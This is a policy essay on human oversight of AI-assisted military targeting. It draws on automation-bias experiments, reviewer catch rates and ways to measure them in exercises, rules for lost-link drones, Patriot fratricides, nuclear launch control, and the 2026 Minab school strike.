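Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, warns that the person using the system may be unable to see flaws in the data. A second reviewer who reads the same file may miss them too, so the rate of errors that get past review would hardly change.

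### What the experiments found

Even a reviewer with good information may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to identify whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers more often if the experimenters had described the adviser as extensively tested.

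Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate their understanding, rather than falling steadily as people knew more about AI. The study provides little evidence about experts because only 25 of its 9,000 participants answered its quiz questions on AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 percent), after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

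Automation bias accounts for only some of the AI errors that went uncorrected, so the cadets can't be assumed to have caught 92 percent of them. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the error didn't count as automation bias. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds, cadets stopped about 69 percent of the AI's errors (77 − 8.3) and the public about 34 percent (52 − 18.2). On these figures, 25 points of the 35-point gap came from the cadets' greater skill at recognizing aircraft, and only 10 from their resistance to bad advice.

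The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and members of the public in 45.1 percent. These figures appear to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right, so they don't measure how often people wrongly rejected good advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in two simulated drone-strike studies, one with 135 students and the other with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

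When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 percent, even though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent among the students and, among the online participants, from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that gave its advice in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid with facial expressions.

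Multiplying the share of participants who were right at first by the share who kept their first answer gives a rough catch rate for these studies too. The true rates were probably a little different, since people whose first answer was right changed it less often.

| Participants | Right before advice | Approximate catch rate | Surviving errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
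| West Point cadets | 77% | 69% | 1.6% |
| Public of similar age and education | 52% | 34% | 3.3% |
| Students, drone simulation | 72% | 30% | 3.5% |
| Online adults, drone simulation | 65% | 21% | 3.9% |

The students began almost as accurate as the cadets but caught less than half as many errors. One likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the students could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory.

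### How far the results apply to trained crews

None of these participants was an experienced targeting officer. The cadets come closest, but they were volunteers from a group of 529, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on sergeants and officers later in their careers. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the difference between the two groups may reflect three more years of using AI. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures and was meant only to make the stakes feel serious.

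Trained crews might do better, because they know their equipment and can ask other units for help. But the experiments were easier than real work in at least two ways. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gave participants good reason to doubt it. The experimenters also chose at random which answers would be wrong, whereas a real system tends to fail on images that people also find hard.

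Asking crews whether they trust AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its errors. In a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often said that they distrusted a machine's morals, and nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. But people can defer to advice without noticing, and they may resist moral advice more than a label on a photograph.

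The percentages in the table therefore cannot be used as estimates for any military unit. They do show that an assumed catch rate of 80 percent needs evidence and could be far too high.

### What raises or lowers the catch rate

More time helps only if the reviewer has other information to check. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked and still deferred to the AI in most cases, while the cadets mostly kept to their own judgment with only 7 or 10 seconds to decide. Whether Israeli officers spent seconds or minutes on each of Lavender's recommendations is disputed, but time is only part of the matter. An officer who spends five minutes rereading the same data that caused the software's error may catch no more errors than one who spends 20 seconds.

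An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical strike that a commander has 90 seconds to authorize and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise on. It proposes that the legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. It also suggests a second authority for riskier strikes and a warning flag when engineers have recently updated the model. These ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have measured how they affect the share of errors caught. Independent evidence is probably the most valuable, because it can expose mistakes that a second person reading the same file would miss.

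Workload affects how many errors reviewers stop because people ration their attention. Suppose reviewers have time to check a third of recommendations properly. If they stop 80 percent of the errors in those and 10 percent in the rest, their overall catch rate is about 33 percent. Doubling the number of recommendations without adding staff would cut it to about 22 percent.

The effect of training is harder to isolate because the cadets, who had studied AI and military decision-making, also differed from the public in other ways. In Kahn and colleagues' analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds significantly predicted who would follow bad advice. A short course on how neural networks work may therefore help less than practice at the identification task, which would at least help reviewers start with the right answer more often. Just Security warns that people who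 rely on AI lose the skills they need to check it.

The timing of the AI's recommendation may also matter. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see it, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overreliance in planning healthy meals, a task with much lower stakes.

A displayed confidence score can make reviewers more or less likely to follow advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good judgment, and it would be if the descriptions were true, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both.

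*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a 2024 paper on non-lethal tasks, suggests that people average their own estimate with the machine's. A reviewer who thought a truck was 30 percent likely to be military, and then saw a misleading score of 94 percent, would settle on 62 percent and might approve the strike. The Cove article proposes reading the score aloud before each authorization, which could make an overconfident system more persuasive unless the crew also hears how often such scores have been right.

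Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore increase the number of errors that get past review. If engineers cut a system's error rate from 5 percent to 2 percent, but reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

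### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

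Human Rights Watch, which sent one of the witnesses, had argued in the June briefing that people defer to machines, often can't see how a system reached its answer, and have too little time because militaries choose to attack so quickly. In its view, a military that creates its own time pressure can't use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. The group wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

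The military says that people remain in charge. In March, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports the steps leading to an attack and AI that controls them.

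Cooper and the critics are partly arguing about different things, because he is describing who decides and they are complaining about how well. A person could make the final decision on every target and still stop only 5 percent of the errors, which would leave the AI close to controlling the outcome. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran by the time Cooper spoke, and at that scale each percentage point of error left after review would mean about 55 wrong targets. Neither the military nor the critics have published a catch rate that would show whether the reviewers make much difference.

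### Measuring a catch rate in an exercise

A headquarters can measure its catch rate by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and counting how many its reviewers stop. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. The planted errors should be copies of mistakes the system has made, including the misleading data behind them. Reviewers should have their normal workload, time limits and sources, and shouldn't know which recommendations are false. Planting errors in live operations would be reckless, because a missed one could kill someone.

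The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95 percent confidence interval:

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

Here c is the expected catch rate and d is the margin of error. If the headquarters expects to catch 80 percent of errors and wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 planted errors. A margin of 10 points needs only 62. If the larger sample gives a catch rate of 80 percent, a cautious official would use the low end of the margin, 75 percent, in the surviving-error formula. For a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the surviving error rate is then 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent.

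Planting 246 errors at the system's real error rate of 5 percent requires 4,920 recommendations. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 246 hours, or about 25 hours for each of ten people. For a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the review takes 1,230 hours. Planting errors more densely saves time but makes reviewers more alert. A headquarters could run part of the exercise with an error rate of 20 percent and part with 5 percent to see how much the catch rate drops as errors become rarer.

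Repeated trials with one reviewer, like repeated images of one truck, give less information than independent trials. If ten reviewers each see 25 errors and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the 250 errors give as much information as about 74 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 9. With fifty reviewers seeing five errors each, the equivalent would be about 179 independent errors and the margin about 6 points, so it is better to use more reviewers and show each of them fewer errors.

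The same exercise would measure how many good recommendations reviewers reject, across thousands of cases. It could also compare procedures, for example by having half the reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Measuring separate catch rates for misread images and outdated records would require a full sample of each type of error.

Testers can plant only known kinds of mistakes. These are likely to be easier to spot, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of mistakes in an exercise than in war.

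## Changing the limit when oversight weakens

The catch rate a headquarters measures in an exercise holds in war only if its reviewers keep roughly the same workload, information and communications. All three can get worse within days, and commanders may not notice, because approvals keep arriving on time.

### Signs that oversight is weakening

| What changes | Why people stop fewer errors | Observable sign |
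|---|---|---|
| Communications fail or slow down | The operator can't see the target, or can't stop the weapon in time | More attacks without a working link; longer delays between command and response |
| The tempo rises | Reviewers have less time to look for contrary evidence | Less time between recommendation and decision |
| Each reviewer gets more recommendations | Reviewers check some properly and skim the rest | More approvals without anyone opening the underlying intelligence |
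| Staff numbers fall | Nobody gives a second opinion | Unfilled shifts; one person signing in two roles |
| One operator supervises more weapons | Several weapons need attention at once | Alerts that queue up or expire unanswered |

A heavier workload alone can sharply reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers with just enough time to check every recommendation properly might catch 80 percent of errors. If the number of recommendations then grows sevenfold, they can properly check only one in seven. If they catch 10 percent of the errors in the rest, their overall catch rate falls to 20 percent (0.8 × 1/7 + 0.1 × 6/7). Growth on that scale is plausible, since Israel's output of targets in Gaza reportedly grew by far more.

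A headquarters can also track how often its reviewers reject recommendations. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones. They will reject 135 in total. They would still reject 100 if the software made no errors, so a drop to 30 would suggest that they had begun approving recommendations without checking them carefully, unless they had become much better at recognizing correct ones. An exercise with planted errors could show which explanation is right.

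When one operator supervises many weapons, a single software flaw can affect them all. Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before its operator corrects it. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to stop each faulty drone, and each drone attacks once a minute. A single drone would make an average of one-third of a wrong attack before it was stopped. If ten drones failed together and the operator stopped them one at a time, the last would keep attacking for 200 seconds, and the ten would make about 18 wrong attacks, 55 times as many as one drone. A single command that stopped all ten would cut the total to about three, if the link still worked.

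### Adjusting the numbers

If a system's error rate is 5 percent, a drop in the catch rate from 80 to 20 percent raises the surviving error rate from 1 to 4 percent. To return to 1 percent under the weaker review, the system's own error rate would have to fall to 0.01 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 percent.

The last column below gives the number of error-free trials that would show the required rate at 95 percent confidence.

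| Catch rate | Surviving errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time | System error rate needed to hold 1% | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 59 |
| 60% | 2% | 2.5% | 119 |
| 40% | 3% | 1.67% | 179 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% | 239 |
| No reviewer | 5% | 1% | 299 |

Human review that stops only 20 percent of errors is barely better than no review. Officials should hold a system with such weak review to nearly the same standard as one that attacks without human review, even if a person formally approves every target.

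A system that passed only the 59-trial test might be good enough to work without reviewers, but nobody would know. The other 240 trials would take 12 days at 20 trials a day. A military that expects jamming or staff shortages should run those trials before a war, when 12 days are easier to spare.

The limit should apply separately to attacks made without a link, because an overall average can hide their higher error rate. If a drone's link works in 90 percent of its attacks and it attacks unreviewed in the rest, with surviving error rates of 1 percent and 5 percent respectively, its overall rate is 1.4 percent (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%). That looks like a small breach of a 1 percent limit, even though the rate in the unreviewed attacks is five times the limit.

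### What a commander can change

A commander cannot cut the software's error rate from 5 to 1.25 percent overnight, and can only change how the unit uses the system or accept more errors.

Raising the confidence threshold for an attack is usually the quickest change. Designers can make this automatic, so that a drone's threshold rises whenever its link drops. A higher threshold causes more missed engagements, and it removes only the errors that score below it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 20 of those have very high scores but come from outdated records. Raising the threshold could eliminate the other 30 errors, but at least 2 percent of the remaining recommendations would still be wrong.

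A commander who narrows the area, the time or the type of target can rely on tests that engineers have already run. For example, a drone that was wrong in 5 percent of all its trials might have been wrong in 1 percent of trials against tanks in open country and 9 percent of trials against trucks near villages. If the commander limits it to tanks in open country, it may be able to work without a reviewer, as long as there were enough trials of that kind to support the lower figure. The enemy would probably respond by moving its tanks into villages, outside the area where the drone is allowed to attack.

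Slowing down can restore the catch rate itself. If recommendations have grown sevenfold, a headquarters can send only the most valuable seventh to its reviewers, who can then check those properly. This is probably the best response when the targets will still be there tomorrow, but it doesn't help with a drone that has lost its link.

A weapon can also abort by default unless a person approves the attack in time. This prevents almost all false engagements during an outage, but it also lets the enemy defend itself cheaply by jamming the link. If jamming blocks the link on 60 percent of flights, the attacker has to launch two and a half times as many drones to make the same number of attacks. A drone that aborts could also endanger people where it lands or crashes, because it is still armed.

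The remaining choice is to accept more errors. A drone with a 4 percent error rate may still harm fewer civilians than artillery that hits the wrong building in 10 percent of attacks. An official who accepts the higher rate should record it with an expiry date, or 4 percent could become the normal limit without anyone having chosen it.

### The rule for lost communications

Under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. People still sometimes cite this rule, but the 2023 version dropped it and has no separate clause on lost or degraded communications.

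The closest rule now in force is a Department of Defense requirement that every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a communications link, it can't get that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

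But losing the link doesn't trigger this rule by itself. A drone with orders to attack radars in a 10-kilometre square for an hour can continue without contact if it can still keep to those limits. A commander who wants it to stop when the link drops has to make a working link one of the constraints.

The directive's definitions still contain part of the old rule. If designers intend a weapon to choose new targets when the link drops, the weapon has an autonomous mode, and three senior officials generally have to approve it before development and again before fielding. The directive also lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, so designers have to reduce the chance that a broken link leads to an unintended engagement, but only to an acceptable level.

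Operator-supervised weapons perhaps get less scrutiny than they should. The directive exempts them from senior review when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment, not people. The weapon may be some distance from the base it protects, and if an enemy jams the link to it, nobody can supervise it, even though the exemption requires supervision.

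### The case for firing sooner

In missile and drone defence, tightening the limit when oversight weakens could be the wrong response. A crew that waits for certainty may lose its only chance to intercept. Deaths from a missile that gets through are as serious as deaths from a false engagement, and there may be many more of them.

In a hypothetical case, a defence system identifies 100 contacts as missiles, but only 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. If the crew fires at once, it destroys 90 percent of the missiles, and nine or ten get through. If it waits 20 seconds, it recognizes four of the five aircraft but destroys only 70 percent of the missiles, so 28 or 29 get through. Waiting therefore saves four aircraft but lets 19 more missiles through. If each aircraft carries two people and each missile that gets through kills three on average, waiting saves eight people from friendly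 fire, but missiles kill 57 more. The crew should therefore fire at once, even though 5 percent of its engagements will be against friendly aircraft, compared with about 1 percent if it waits.

A missed engagement can be deadly. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

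The Pentagon has applied similar reasoning to administrative delays. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum covers matters such as radio frequencies and safety reviews, not the decision to fire. Hegseth later issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

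The argument for firing sooner is strong, but it depends on most contacts being real threats and on mistakes doing relatively little harm. If one of the five aircraft were an airliner with 200 people aboard, waiting would probably save more lives than it lost. The memorandum concerns bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where most aircraft overhead are civilian.

### What the Patriot inquiries found

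The American Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 are a good test of the argument. They used a largely automatic firing procedure, which the Defense Science Board said would suit heavy missile attacks. None of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at caused damage or deaths, but the two mistaken shootdowns killed three aircrew. If fast firing stopped even one missile that would have killed four people, it saved more people than the errors killed.

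That defence is much weaker for the British Tornado, which the system classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar. The system's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were also very broad, because they covered models used worldwide instead of just those Iraq might use.

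The Tornado was the only contact that American batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war, so their error rate for that kind of target was one out of one. A single case is weak evidence, but Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so a real anti-radiation missile was unlikely. Even if such a missile would have killed ten soldiers and a mistake would kill two airmen, the cost-weighted rule would justify firing only if the contact had more than about a 17 percent chance of being a missile (2 / (2 + 10)), and the true probability was almost certainly lower.

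Weakened oversight also contributed to the shootdown of the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace and had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly. Yet the rules still let the isolated battery fire in self-defence, and the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

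When the threat is ballistic missiles, it is fair to argue that an isolated crew most needs the freedom to defend itself, since nobody else may be able to warn it. Against an anti-radiation missile, a crew can sometimes switch off its radar instead, although this leaves the troops it protects exposed and doesn't fool every missile.

The American inquiry put more weight on the Tornado's faulty transponder than the British inquiry, which listed it among several contributory factors. The American inquiry concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, so stricter obedience to them would not have saved the aircraft.

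The US Navy F/A-18 shot down on 2 April is a different case. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that operators at two batteries were involved. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the inquiry's public summary, reported that both batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not explain the misidentification or identify the procedures violated. But the case shows that agreement between two batteries is weak evidence when both use the same kind of radar and software.

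On balance, the inquiries support firing quickly at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack and setting a much stricter limit when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, even though it expected future wars to put Patriot under greater strain.

### Weapons that attack after losing their link

There is less reason to let an attacking weapon continue without a person than a missile defense system, because breaking off an attack usually means a missed target rather than deaths beneath an incoming missile. Militaries increasingly build attacking weapons that can continue anyway, since jamming would otherwise defeat them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) uses the term "last mile targeting" for AI that takes over in weapons with limited autonomy or a lost connection.

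In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security. If a drone lost its radio signal, it could still adjust its flight path, identify and prioritize targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a selected target without a link, though an operator usually flew the weapon until its final dive.

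Russia's V2U seems to go further. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later described it as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report described a possible earlier case in Libya, where government forces used Turkish Kargu-2 drones without a data link to attack convoys and retreating fighters. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously.

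Nobody appears to have published a false engagement rate for any of these weapons after they lose their link. Ukraine said its airfield raid involved 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials said about 20 aircraft were hit. Those counts equal 35 and 17 percent of the number of drones, but neither percentage measures how often the drones attacked the wrong thing. Several drones may have attacked the same bomber, and a drone that missed may have just hit the runway.

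The airfield raid was probably a relatively safe use of this technology, because bombers are large and distinctive and few civilians are near them. A drone that searches for trucks on a public road after losing its link has a much harder task, even if its software is just as accurate.

The risk also grows with the time since a person last saw the target. Suppose each minute without a link carries a 2 percent chance that the drone starts tracking the wrong object or that a civilian arrives. After 10 seconds the risk is about 0.3 percent, but after 20 minutes it is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). To keep the risk below 1 percent, the drone would have to strike within about 30 seconds of losing the link or break off the attack. A military could measure the real figure in trials and set a time limit for each type of target.

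### Why nuclear weapons are an exception

States with nuclear weapons have been unwilling to let any measured error rate justify an automatic launch. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write such a ban into American law, as members of both parties had proposed in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association.

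One reason is the harm a single error could do. If a system judged 100 ambiguous warnings a year and wrongly launched in one case in a million, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 0.5 percent. If such a war killed 100 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 500,000. Demonstrating even that error rate would take about three million error-free trials, and no test could convincingly imitate the start of a nuclear war.

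A machine trained on past warnings to recognize nuclear attacks would have no real example to learn from, because every warning of a nuclear attack on a nuclear power has been false. When Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 to be false, he could instead draw on a general sense that a real attack would look different.

A launch decision also involves more than identifying an attack. A leader who knows a warning is correct might still refuse to retaliate, wait for more information or try to stop the war, and testers have no agreed right answer for scoring that choice. Keeping a person in charge may reassure rivals that a software fault won't start a war, and so give them less reason to strike first in a crisis.

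The main counterargument is again speed. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive within about 10 minutes and kill a country's leaders before they decided anything. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if nuclear explosions had cut off contact with the leadership, but it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. Some American analysts have proposed a more automated equivalent.

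But delaying retaliation usually does less harm than delaying missile defence. A crew that fires an interceptor too late cannot stop the missile, whereas a country with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate hours or days after an attack. The case for automation is stronger for a country whose few missiles could all be destroyed on the ground, though such a country could also make its missiles harder to find.

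According to the Arms Control Association, the proposed American ban does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Software could also produce the warning a president relies on. If the warning were wrong, a president with six minutes to decide and no independent evidence might be no better at catching the mistake than an overworked reviewer.

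## The Minab school strike and errors in targeting data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American targeting data still listed it as military. The US military hasn't formally accepted responsibility, but its preliminary inquiry found that American forces fired the missiles, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks.

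AI may have helped put the school on the strike list. But the underlying error was in the data, so an accuracy test of the software might not have found it.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them. The New York Times (2026) found in later images that the watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the grounds had play areas and a sports field. The school had blue and pink walls and appeared in Iranian business listings.

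In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

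The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by. Other accounts mention only two missiles.

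The counts of the dead also differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Earlier figures were higher. Iranian officials spoke in March of at least 175 deaths, and state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died (182 in total). The UN figure is probably the best available because it is later and comes from investigators outside the Iranian government.

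### How the school reached the strike list

American forces planned much of the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines intelligence, marks and ranks possible targets, and helps staff match them with weapons and fuel. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for Maven. The system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

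Software can suggest a target that people identified years earlier. The base at Minab was probably such a target, according to the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been on a list that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, has compiled over decades. They said AI currently helps more with unknown or moving targets than with fixed ones like this.

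Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrongly labelled the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command then used that data to create coordinates for the missiles. Under American doctrine, they should have confirmed that the building was still a military objective. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are also expected to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

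Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Military lawyers review the target list, but a lawyer who sees only the label "naval base" has little reason to object. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again and can send anything odd to software that compares old and new satellite images. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the vetting for Minab.

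The label was therefore wrong long before Maven could have used it. Just Security suggests that the software may still have made matters worse by giving the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence." An officer might reasonably assume that a system drawing on so many sources had checked them against each other.

The same kind of error can occur without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

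### People, warnings or AI

Little of what is known about the cause comes from official sources. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The more detailed explanations rely mostly on anonymous sources.

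| Account | Source | Main cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | People briefed on the preliminary military inquiry | Old DIA data that nobody rechecked | Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be to blame |
| Albergotti, March | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed or failed to record changes at the site | AI might have caught the mistake |
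| CNN, July | Three anonymous sources | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the data was old | The target-development platform contained the warnings |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review | Flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts | Overreliance on AI contributed |

These accounts are mostly compatible. Analysts could have failed to update the database, commanders could have ignored its age, and staff could have trusted Maven too much, all in the same strike. The accounts differ more over how much commanders knew and how much AI mattered.

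CNN's sources said senior officials received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment on the claims (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

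If the sources are right, expediency is a weak excuse for not checking the target. A fixed building would still have been there after an analyst looked at a new photograph, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Commanders could have left unchecked targets out of the first wave. They might have lost some surprise against a few real bases, but they could have struck the most important ones first while checking the others.

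AI's role is harder to judge. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than human analysts, and that even an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible if the software has current images and instructions to look for civilian use, but much less so if it receives the label "naval base" and treats it as correct.

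Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People could still have caused the original error, since the system could have recommended the school because it was mislabeled. The headline of Erfan's newsletter summary of Bloomberg's report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), overstates AI's role, since the summary itself lists overreliance on AI as one of several contributing factors.

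David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human decision wouldn't rule out automation bias. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the school strike. As with Project Maven in Somalia, the public can't tell how much the software influenced the choice of target.

The Pentagon's handling of the evidence has made these disputes harder to settle. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two, which pointed to American responsibility. But by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but another of CNN's sources disagreed.

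The independent investigator reportedly submitted a report to Central Command in April. The official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. On 13 July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the report was still unpublished in late October. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

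### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

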